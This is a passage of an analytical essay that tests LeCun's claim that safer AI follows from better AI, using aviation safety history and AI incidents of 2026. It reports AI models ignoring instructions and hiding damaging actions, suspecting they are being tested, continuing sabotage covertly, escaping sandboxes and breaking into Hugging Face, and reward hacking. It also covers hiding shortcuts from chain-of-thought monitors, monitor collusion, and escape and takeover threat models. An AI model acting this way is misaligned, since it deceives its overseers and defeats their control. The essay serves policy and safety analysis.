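Airlines show that *p* can fall faster than *N* grows. *The Fatality Rate* (1960), a table in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gives figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. In 1959, 28 fatal accidents killed 625 passengers, or 1.06 per 100 million passenger-miles. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026) reports 296 deaths in 2024 and an ICAO count of 9,098 billion passenger-kilometres, which works out to about 0.005 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles.

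| | 1959 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-miles | 59 billion | 5,650 billion | 96 times as many |
| Deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | 1.06 | 0.005 | About 200 times lower |
| Deaths | 625 | 296 | Down by about half |

At the 1959 fatality rate, the air traffic of 2024 would have killed about 60,000 people. ICAO's early figures left out the Soviet Union and the recent ones include people on the ground, but these differences are far too small to explain the improvement.

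The trend has continued in recent decades. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares 2016–2025 with the decade before. Departures rose by 22% and the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%, so their number fell by about half. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016 (IATA, 2026). Paul Hayes of the aviation data company Cirium puts the risk of death at one per 27 million passengers in the five years to 2024, down from one per 1.8 million in the 1990s.

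This is good evidence for LeCun, especially as newer aircraft are safer than older ones. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), jets of the generation that began in 1980 have a ten-year average of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, and those of the generation that began in 1988 have 0.04. But Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and says that engineers developed some of the new technology specifically for safety. Two of the improvements came from systems other than the engines. Cockpit navigation displays and terrain warnings helped cut crashes into the ground by 87% from one generation to the next, and computerised controls that keep a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits helped cut losses of control by 91%.

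Aviation also had two advantages that AI may lack.

Air passenger traffic grew slowly, by about 7% a year between 1959 and 2024, while the death rate fell by about 8% a year. That small difference, sustained for 65 years, halved the number of deaths. If the use of an AI system triples in a year, its failure rate has to fall by two-thirds that year just to keep the number of failures constant.

The harm from a single crash also has a limit. That harm has grown as aircraft have become larger. The average fatal accident killed 22 passengers in 1959, while the four that ICAO counted in 2025 killed 387 people, an average of about 97. But even the largest airliner carries only several hundred people, and a crash in one country doesn't cause crashes in others. Nobody knows of a similar limit for an AI system that can copy itself or operate thousands of computers.

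Even with that limit, one accident can cause most of a year's deaths. ICAO recorded fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024 but more deaths, because an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad and killed 260 people. All the other accidents that year killed 127. (Boeing and Airbus both leave the crash out of their statistics for now because investigators haven't established the cause.) ICAO concluded that the industry had become very good at preventing accidents but still struggled to eliminate rare catastrophes. In a field where the worst accident could be thousands of times worse than the typical one, several good years would be weak evidence about the total risk.

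### The careful guide on the harder mountain

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public in April 2026. In the system card, Anthropic described the model as the best aligned it had released, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. To explain how both could be true, it compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. Such a guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire them for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that these harder, more remote climbs "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

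Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It covers harm the model might cause by acting against its developers' wishes, not honest mistakes or misuse. It divides this risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on tests of whether it would attempt harm. But Anthropic's staff used it more widely and with less supervision than any earlier model, and its skill with software made it better at getting around restrictions.

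The main problem Anthropic found was that the model sometimes ignored instructions when it met a technical obstacle, even if this could cause damage. In fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs (1 in 500,000), it was also dishonest about such actions or made them harder to notice. At that rate, a billion outputs would still include up to 2,000 cases. Anthropic found no sign that the model had a hidden goal.

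Verma and Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, object to the comparison with a mountain guide because climbers choose their guide and their mountain, while most people have no say in how companies use AI. Verma and Tkeshelashvili instead compare people to passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine and, to some extent, the aircraft itself. The image is LeCun's, but they use it to argue for closer control.

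Their objection is fair about consent, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's arithmetic, which depends only on people giving harder work to a more capable system. The claim that the model was so well aligned is more open to doubt. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, it privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. AISI never saw it start sabotaging research on its own, but when AISI placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued about twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly.

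Anthropic's account is unlikely to persuade LeCun, who told Forlini that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "completely deluded". But Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to describe its best model as its riskiest. It also concluded that it would have to speed up its work on safety measures to keep the risk from later models low. If the turbojet claim held for these models, a more capable and better aligned model should have needed less of that work.

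A skilled guide can also stay on easy slopes. Anthropic did something similar by giving the model only to selected organisations. It said this reduced the risk from outside use so much that its report didn't need to consider that risk. The increase in risk therefore depended on what people let the model do.

### Three ways for risk to grow

Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Its analysis, *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, gives three main reasons.

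**A more capable system may be more likely to work against its developers.** Redwood expects future systems to do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read, which would make it easier for them to deceive their developers without being caught. Redwood also expects more of their ability to come from long periods of reinforcement learning.

The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader during such training, but Olmo 3 didn't. Mythos Preview scored better on alignment than its predecessors, but Anthropic trusted that result partly because it thought the model was too poor at keeping secrets to hide a bad goal throughout the tests. Anthropic was less confident of this than it had been for earlier models, because Mythos Preview was better at some kinds of concealment. If that trend continues, a good test result will be weaker evidence of alignment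 with each new model.

**People will use more capable systems more often and give them more access.** AI agents are limited today partly because they aren't good enough to work alone. Once they are, companies will have to spend time and money to check everything they do. This reason is the best supported of the three, because it describes what Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview. It is also the one people can do the most about, because companies decide which permissions to grant.

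**A more capable system has a better chance of causing serious harm if it tries.** Redwood distinguishes between sabotaging assigned work, escaping human control and taking over the world. There is good evidence that the skills needed for an escape are improving, such as the break-ins to AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two kinds of barrier the company used for its most autonomous agents. But barriers can improve too, and companies already use AI to monitor AI. There is no comparable evidence about a takeover, which Redwood says would be hard for an AI system even if its developer were reckless.

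These effects multiply, so if the chance of misalignment, the number of opportunities and the chance of success all double, the risk becomes eight times as large. Redwood's rough estimates rise even more steeply. In the essay, Redwood equates the risk from AI that makes AI research three times as fast with about a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AI that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25% for AI that can do all the research without people.

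These numbers are guesses, and the author calls them very uncertain. They assume a company that makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment but still does whatever is useful for other reasons. LeCun recommends something very close to this, so the numbers are in effect estimates of the risk of following his advice. He would say that they concern LLMs, which he expects objective-driven systems to replace, but companies are already using LLMs to speed up AI research.

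### When people stop checking

Reliability can also weaken the checks that catch the remaining failures. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in a 1993 experiment. In a simplified flight simulation, volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch.

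The system was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers and alternated between good and poor periods for others. Volunteers caught about 82% of the faults it missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they did well in both cases. So they could spot the faults, but they had learned to give their attention to other tasks.

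In that experiment, whether the system's reliability was steady mattered more than how high it was. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo later varied how reliable the system was and found that people monitored it less well as it became more reliable. These were laboratory tasks, and a professional with a job to lose may be more careful. Still, airline pilots had a similar problem when engine faults became so rare that many crews had never seen a real one.

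Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 reports, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. Then 1 report in 1,000 goes out with an error. A new version makes a tenth as many errors. If the reviewer stays as careful as before, only 1 report in 10,000 goes out with one. If the reviewer now catches only 30%, 7 in 10,000 do, and most of the improvement is lost. If the company drops the review because the system is so good, the rate returns to 1 in 1,000.

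That may be sensible, since reviewing takes time and the company gets the same quality for less money. But the reviewer was also the person most likely to notice something new, such as a kind of error nobody had thought to test for.

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview couldn't seriously sabotage safety research, partly because the company didn't trust the model to do any critical part of that research without human review. Staff check important results because the model makes innocent mistakes, and the same checks would probably catch deliberate ones. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable, since staff would then have less reason to check their work.

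Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans so that staff find something often enough to stay alert. A company could plant errors in an AI system's work for the same reason. This would help, but the company would have to do it specifically for safety, since improving the AI system wouldn't provide it.

### Spending safety on performance

Developers may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it, as drivers sometimes do. In a Munich experiment in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because drivers with the brakes drove less carefully.

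Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues studied the same possibility for AI in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. In their model, competing developers divide their effort between performance, which helps them beat their rivals, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. A discovery in safety research makes any given level of performance less dangerous, but it also makes it more attractive to aim for a higher level. The overall risk may therefore fall by less than it would if developers kept performance the same, or it may rise.

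A much simpler calculation with a single developer shows how. Suppose the chance of an accident is *k* × (performance)², so doubling performance makes an accident four times as likely. The developer earns $2 million for each unit of performance and loses $1 billion if there is an accident. At first, *k* is 0.01%, and the developer profits most at a performance of 10. Then researchers find a way to halve *k*.

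| | Performance | Chance of an accident | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | 1% | $10 million |
| After it, with the same performance | 10 | 0.5% | $15 million |
| After it, with 41% more performance | 14.1 | 1% | $18.3 million |
| After it, with twice the performance | 20 | 2% | $20 million |

The discovery would halve the danger if performance stayed the same, but the developer does best by doubling performance, which doubles the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. The developer is better off because its extra income outweighs its extra losses. But if an accident also costs the public $1 billion, the public's expected loss rises from $10 million to $20 million.

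The result depends heavily on how much customers will pay for more performance. If they want no more than 10 units, the developer has no reason to build a more powerful system, and the chance of an accident stays at 0.5%. Roughly this happened with airliners, whose speed has hardly changed since the 1960s. But a developer that uses the discovery only to reduce risk may lose customers to a competitor that uses it to improve performance.

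Airlines traded some of their safety gains for performance when they began flying twin-engined jets across oceans, but only within the limits set by the FAA's ETOPS rules. No regulator sets such limits for AI agents, so each company decides how much more freedom to give a safer agent.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

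OpenAI published its findings in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that, weeks earlier, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He blamed the leaky sandboxes, poor oversight and a lack of basic cybersecurity understanding at many AI labs. Others who disagree with him about much else share part of this diagnosis. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) approvingly quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies need far better testing and sandboxing. Seth was objecting to a popular retelling that described the agents as a series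 of secret civilisations.

But LeCun's view that the agents simply did as they were asked is at best incomplete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses gaps in the company's safeguards, but also misalignment, reward hacking, unauthorised communication and difficult tasks that offered the agents no safe way out. The two accounts are compatible if the agents pursued their assigned task in ways OpenAI didn't want. In that case, a better sandbox would have contained the problem without removing it.

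LeCun's reply supports his broader optimism in one respect. If ordinary engineering mistakes caused the incident, engineers can correct them without first solving a deep problem about machine intelligence, just as they made turbojets safe without discovering a general theory of turbojet safety.

The agents' escape from the sandbox is harder to reconcile with the idea that better AI is safer AI. A weak agent might have spent months in the same flawed sandbox without finding a way out. The flaw became dangerous because the agents were good enough to use it, so OpenAI would have had to improve the sandbox just to stay as safe as it had been with weaker models.

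Companies also don't always prevent accidents that are preventable, such as the disc burst on United Airlines Flight 232. LeCun's comparison with General Electric and Snecma relies on their engineers thinking about safety all the time. But by his own account, many of the labs building today's most capable agents don't understand the security that the agents' safety depends on.

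## Trial and error, and when rules should come

LeCun argues that AI will advance gradually, that companies will try each new system on a small scale, and that engineers will correct what goes wrong before they deploy it widely. He doesn't claim that they will prevent every accident. He expects guardrails to improve in the same way. He told TIME that designing them is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people", and legislatures amend laws when people find ways round them.

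Airliners did become safe this way, though TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. LeCun accepts that AI's mistakes may hurt some people, so the note doesn't refute him. But it does raise the question of how aviation could lose so many passengers and still learn from the crashes.

### The Comet crashes

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they thought most likely, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

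The engineers had guessed wrong. Investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as happens on every flight. The metal tore after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because repeated stress had started cracks at the corners of openings in the cabin. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and a new version entered service in 1958.

Learning of this kind depends on four conditions.

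1. Failures are survivable. The two crashes killed 56 people, but they didn't stop anyone from building a better aircraft.
2. Somebody notices them. An airliner that falls into the sea can't go unreported for long.
3. Repair keeps pace with change. After the second crash, the Comets stayed on the ground until engineers understood the fault.
4. People share the lessons. A public inquiry published the findings while Boeing and Douglas were developing jets of their own.

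### Space probes and nuclear reactors

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that AI's failures will remain survivable. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can safely study an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower people, but that their methods must also work on one strong enough to do so, with no second attempt if they fail.

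They compare this with building a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software for charging its batteries. The update overwrote the data that kept its antenna pointing at Earth, and NASA never heard from it again.

Their other comparison is with nuclear reactors, which can go wrong faster than people can react. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms. The reaction is steady if each split causes exactly one more on average. About 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, some after many seconds, and operators depend on that delay. If each split causes 1.003 more, the power rises slowly enough for them to correct it. If each causes 1.01 more, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times within a second. At Chernobyl in 1986,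 the emergency shutdown made matters worse because the tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction as they went in.

LeCun replies that no single error will be fatal, because nobody will suddenly switch on an all-powerful system. People will first have worked with many weaker systems and fixed their faults.

Events so far support him. The break-in at Hugging Face was survivable, and OpenAI stopped when something went wrong again. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. This is how trial and error should work, although the September escape suggests that OpenAI hadn't learned enough from July.

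But gradual progress only helps if weak systems have faults similar to those of strong ones. A system that would seize control of a data centre if it could may behave perfectly while it can't, so engineers would see nothing to correct. LeCun's reply also has to hold for every generation of AI. If each had a 1% chance of a failure people couldn't recover from, the chance of at least one in 20 generations would be about 18%. Aviation never faced such a risk, because no crash could have ended flying altogether.

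Reactors are in some ways an encouraging example, because engineers learned to run them after serious accidents. But they did so under strict rules, and in most countries nobody may start a power reactor without a licence.

### How much warning to expect

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, shares some of LeCun's optimism about gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument that if someone can build an impressive machine today, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. World-changing AI should therefore have obvious forerunners, which would give people time to prepare.

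In 2023 Christiano responded that LeCun went too far in calling a "hard takeoff", in which AI far surpasses human ability almost at once, "utterly impossible". Christiano considered the most sudden versions very unlikely, but he put the chance of a takeoff lasting only months at more than 10%, depending on the definition, and thought LeCun was implicitly ruling that out too.

Christiano saw two main disagreements, over how much warning people would get and how reliably a company such as Meta, where LeCun then worked, would stop if it couldn't make its AI safe. He also distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. LeCun's position is closer to the second claim, which gives people who disagree about the danger a shared reason to want better measurements and institutions that can slow development down.

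A warning may also be hard to recognise. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. So even people with access to the internal data couldn't be sure whether the models had crossed it.

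### Failures that nobody sees

An AI agent may cheat on a task and deliver something that looks like honest work. One of the best ways to catch it is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many LLMs write out before they act or answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this opportunity as lucky, since nothing guarantees that future models will reason in words people can read. The paper identifies badly specified rewards as one threat to this opportunity. Other threats include models that reason without writing anything down, and developers who accidentally let the written reasoning affect a model's grade.

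Of these, internal reasoning is the hardest to reconcile with LeCun's turbojet claim. If a better model can solve a problem without writing down its reasoning, it may also be able to cheat without leaving a written trace, which would make it harder to check than a weaker model in that respect.

Accidentally grading an agent's written reasoning could hide faults instead of removing them. If a developer penalises an agent for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also depends on the written reasoning, the agent may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

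Suppose an agent takes 100 shortcuts a week and reports 90 of them. After a change in training, it still takes 100 but reports only 60. Its developer sees what looks like a one-third improvement and may give the agent more important work. The aviation equivalent would be an engine that failed as often as before, but with fewer of the failures showing on the pilots' instruments.

LeCun could reply that researchers are already working on such faults, and the paper on badly specified rewards did begin to reduce the one it identified. But developers can correct a hidden fault only if they have another way to detect it, and outsiders have little idea how well developers can detect such faults.

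*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) tries to make such problems easier to track. It treats monitoring as dependent on a chain of five conditions, each of which can fail separately. Even if the reasoning is honest and readable, for example, the monitor may be too weak to spot the harm, or may collude with the model it is watching. The paper proposes that developers give outsiders access to the reasoning and publish four indicators. Two concern the reasoning itself, including whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, and two concern how well monitoring works. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

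### Can repairs keep up?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability is doubling about every 3.6 months. The NTSB took about 15 months to publish its report on United Airlines Flight 232. At the estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow almost twentyfold over a similar period, and a system that caused an accident might be long out of use before anyone had explained the accident.

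METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

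Replacing systems faster leaves users less time to find each one's flaws. Suppose that every six months, users find half of a system's remaining serious flaws. After two years they have found 94% of them. If the company replaces the system after three months, they have found only 29%. Those discoveries remain useful if the successor has similar flaws, but users have to start much of the search again if its new abilities bring new kinds of flaw.

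LeCun could fairly stress that a developer can correct a model and send the new version to every customer in a day, while airlines need years to replace a faulty part across a fleet. AI can also help find and fix the faults, as it already does in computer security. Lessons from one machine can remain useful after it is retired, since manufacturers still allow for hidden flaws in the kind of disc that burst in 1989.

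These advantages matter only if somebody knows what to fix. Finding the cause is the slow part of learning from a failure, and the pace of AI development leaves less time for it. The Comet engineers made their first repairs in only about two months, but they repaired the wrong things.

### Who investigates an AI accident?

Aviation has an unusually good system for sharing information about accidents and near misses. Under an international agreement dating from 1951, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The NTSB can compel companies to hand over evidence, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct it. Since 1976 NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses, which let the industry learn from mistakes that killed nobody. Pilots and others who submit these reports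 gain some protection from penalties.

AI has the beginnings of such a system. METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved, reasoned and worked together. Unlike the NTSB, METR is a private organisation and depends on companies for access.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, and the law doesn't create a body to determine what caused each incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The US government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

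Commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle in AI than in aviation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The comparison is imperfect because this was an assessment of progress, not an accident report. But an honest account of how an agent broke out of its sandbox might also reveal how its makers had trained it to be so capable, while a report on a cracked disc rarely reveals as much.

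AI therefore meets LeCun's conditions only in part. Its failures have been survivable so far, but some may go unnoticed, new systems arrive faster than investigators can work, and companies share only some of what they learn. Rules could reduce these three problems, but LeCun thinks it is too early for many of them.

### Jets before their time

LeCun argues that nobody can sensibly restrict a technology before it exists. In 2023 he said that until researchers have a half-credible design for human-level AI, debating its safety is like "discussing the sex of angels", a proverbial example of pointless theological debate.

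LeCun made the argument again in June 2026, after the political scientist Francis Fukuyama shared a proposal for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. LeCun replied that such a ban was like restricting jet engines before anyone had invented them.

The proposal came from Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, not from Fukuyama himself. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that countries could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers and on enormous data centres. Almost all the best chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Satellites can spot the data centres. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and export controls.

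Miotti responds to the "too early" objection by arguing that waiting would make a ban harder to enforce. If better algorithms and chips allow someone to build superintelligence with far less equipment, inspectors may no longer be able to find it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make a similar point about their own plan, which would prohibit dangerous research as well as finished systems. They think the plan would work technically if countries adopted it today, but further advances could weaken it. They also admit the political will doesn't yet exist.

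Jets are a poor comparison on this point. A government that ignored jet engines in 1930 could still regulate them in 1950, because they were still large, expensive and easy to find. But LeCun can fairly reply that nobody knows what a superintelligent system would look like, so a ban based on today's chips might miss the dangerous design and restrict many harmless ones.

The history of aviation law gives each side something to use.

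| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Governments meeting in The Hague agree not to drop explosives from balloons or by similar new methods for five years |
| 1903 | The Wright brothers fly the first successful aeroplane |
| 1911 | Britain and the state of Connecticut pass their first laws on flying |
| 1919 | The Paris Convention requires aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness |
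| 1921 | Maxime Guillaume applies for a French patent on a turbojet, which he never builds |
| 1926 | The Air Commerce Act gives the American government power to inspect aircraft and license pilots |
| 1930 | Frank Whittle applies for a British patent on a turbojet |
| 1937 | The first experimental turbojets run |
| 1939 | The first turbojet aircraft flies in Germany |
| 1952 | The Comet becomes the first jet airliner in service |

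LeCun is right that lawmakers in 1920 couldn't have written useful rules about turbine blades. Even Whittle would have struggled to tell them what to test. But governments had already begun to certify aircraft by then, and by the time jets carried passengers, there were inspectors and investigators who could deal with them. They didn't prevent the Comet crashes, but Britain already had a system for investigating the causes.

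The agreement of 1899 is the closest precedent for Miotti's treaty. It covered bombing from aircraft four years before the first aeroplane, so countries can restrict a technology before it is invented. But the ban expired, and several great powers that refused to join its renewal in 1907 bombed one another's cities in the First World War. An early ban needs continuing support from the countries most able to break it.

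The timing argument is much stronger against detailed technical rules than against institutions. A 2026 law specifying how engineers should design a superintelligent system's guardrails would probably be useless, but lawmakers can require companies to report serious incidents without knowing how such a system will work.

### Products and research

LeCun has supported some regulation. In April 2023 he and the computer scientist Andrew Ng discussed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. LeCun said he favoured regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development, which produces the knowledge needed to make products safer. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he also agreed with Ng that working harder on AI safety and alignment would be more constructive than a blanket pause. A year later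 he said that AI needs no specific provisions to make it safe.

The distinction between products and research works well for most machines. An engine on a test stand can hurt only the people near it, while one on an airliner can kill hundreds of passengers. But aviation's rules start before the product is finished. In the United States, a company needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, and must test it over water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. Engineers may study any design they like, but the FAA limits whom they may endanger while trying it out.

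AI companies can endanger outsiders before they have a product to sell. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, and the September escape happened during training. A law that applied only to products would have covered neither incident. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face incident on leaky sandboxes, so he could accept an equivalent of the FAA's rule on test flights, under which researchers could study anything but would have to contain dangerous experiments.

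The most direct reply to the timing argument is that capable systems already exist. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, LeCun's former employer. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capability could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing this research. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that people should build these tools "before we need them".

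LeCun thinks the signatories are wrong about where LLMs lead, because human-level AI will need a different design. If he is right, the jet engine in his analogy hasn't been invented yet. But an agent that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous now, even if LLMs never lead to human-level AI. The timing argument is a reason to delay rules about hypothetical machines, so it doesn't apply to rules about LLMs.

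### Two proposals from November 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves quickly while politics moves slowly. He wanted to regulate AI roughly as the FAA regulates aviation, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need outside testing, and the government could block unsafe ones. LeCun also looks to aviation, but his model is the engine maker rather than the regulator.

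Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block both releases and internal work.
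- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much more capable model might have to wait before helping to build its successor.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether. He suggests the wait might last 60 to 90 days. At the current rate of progress, the length of task AI can complete would grow by roughly 45% to 75% in that time, so the delay would give evaluators a useful but brief chance to find problems. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

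LeCun could accept some of the testing, since he supports testing products. He would object mainly to the power to block training, which would restrict research. Amodei supports that power because he thinks a single careless company could endanger everyone, even if all the others behaved well.

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

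OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5, so a lower number is better. LeCun would presumably object, since he thinks no single number can measure intelligence. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a company allows a model to do.

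The proposal works much like the ETOPS rules, which let twin-engined airliners fly further from an airport as their engines proved more reliable. But the FAA set a maximum engine shutdown rate, checked compliance and could withdraw permission. As Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Such a limit would deal directly with failures that nobody sees, although monitoring might deteriorate before anyone agreed on the limit.

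### Would the rules favour the leaders?

Companies that write the rules may write them to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself and wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

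LeCun shares the suspicion but draws a different conclusion. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wrote in November 2026 that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Anthropic says it has never sought to ban open models. LeCun had also told Forlini that warnings about AI killing everyone were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two complaints are compatible if frightening the public drives customers away from Anthropic but wins it favourable laws.

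The economic worry is reasonable whatever Amodei's motives are. If outside testing cost $20 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it to test one model, while a company with $40 million would spend half. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, so a law requiring them to be able to withdraw any advanced model would in effect ban open models at that level. LeCun, who fears concentrated control of AI more than misuse, would consider this a serious harm, even if the law prevented some accidents.

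Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to incumbents by paying for the tests, or by giving the power to set limits to an agency that the companies don't control. They probably couldn't remove it altogether. Newcomers can hardly enter the jet engine industry, which LeCun holds up as a model of safety. Nearly all large airliner engines now come from General Electric, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and Safran, alone or in partnerships. Certification is only one of the reasons, because developing a new engine would cost billions even without it.
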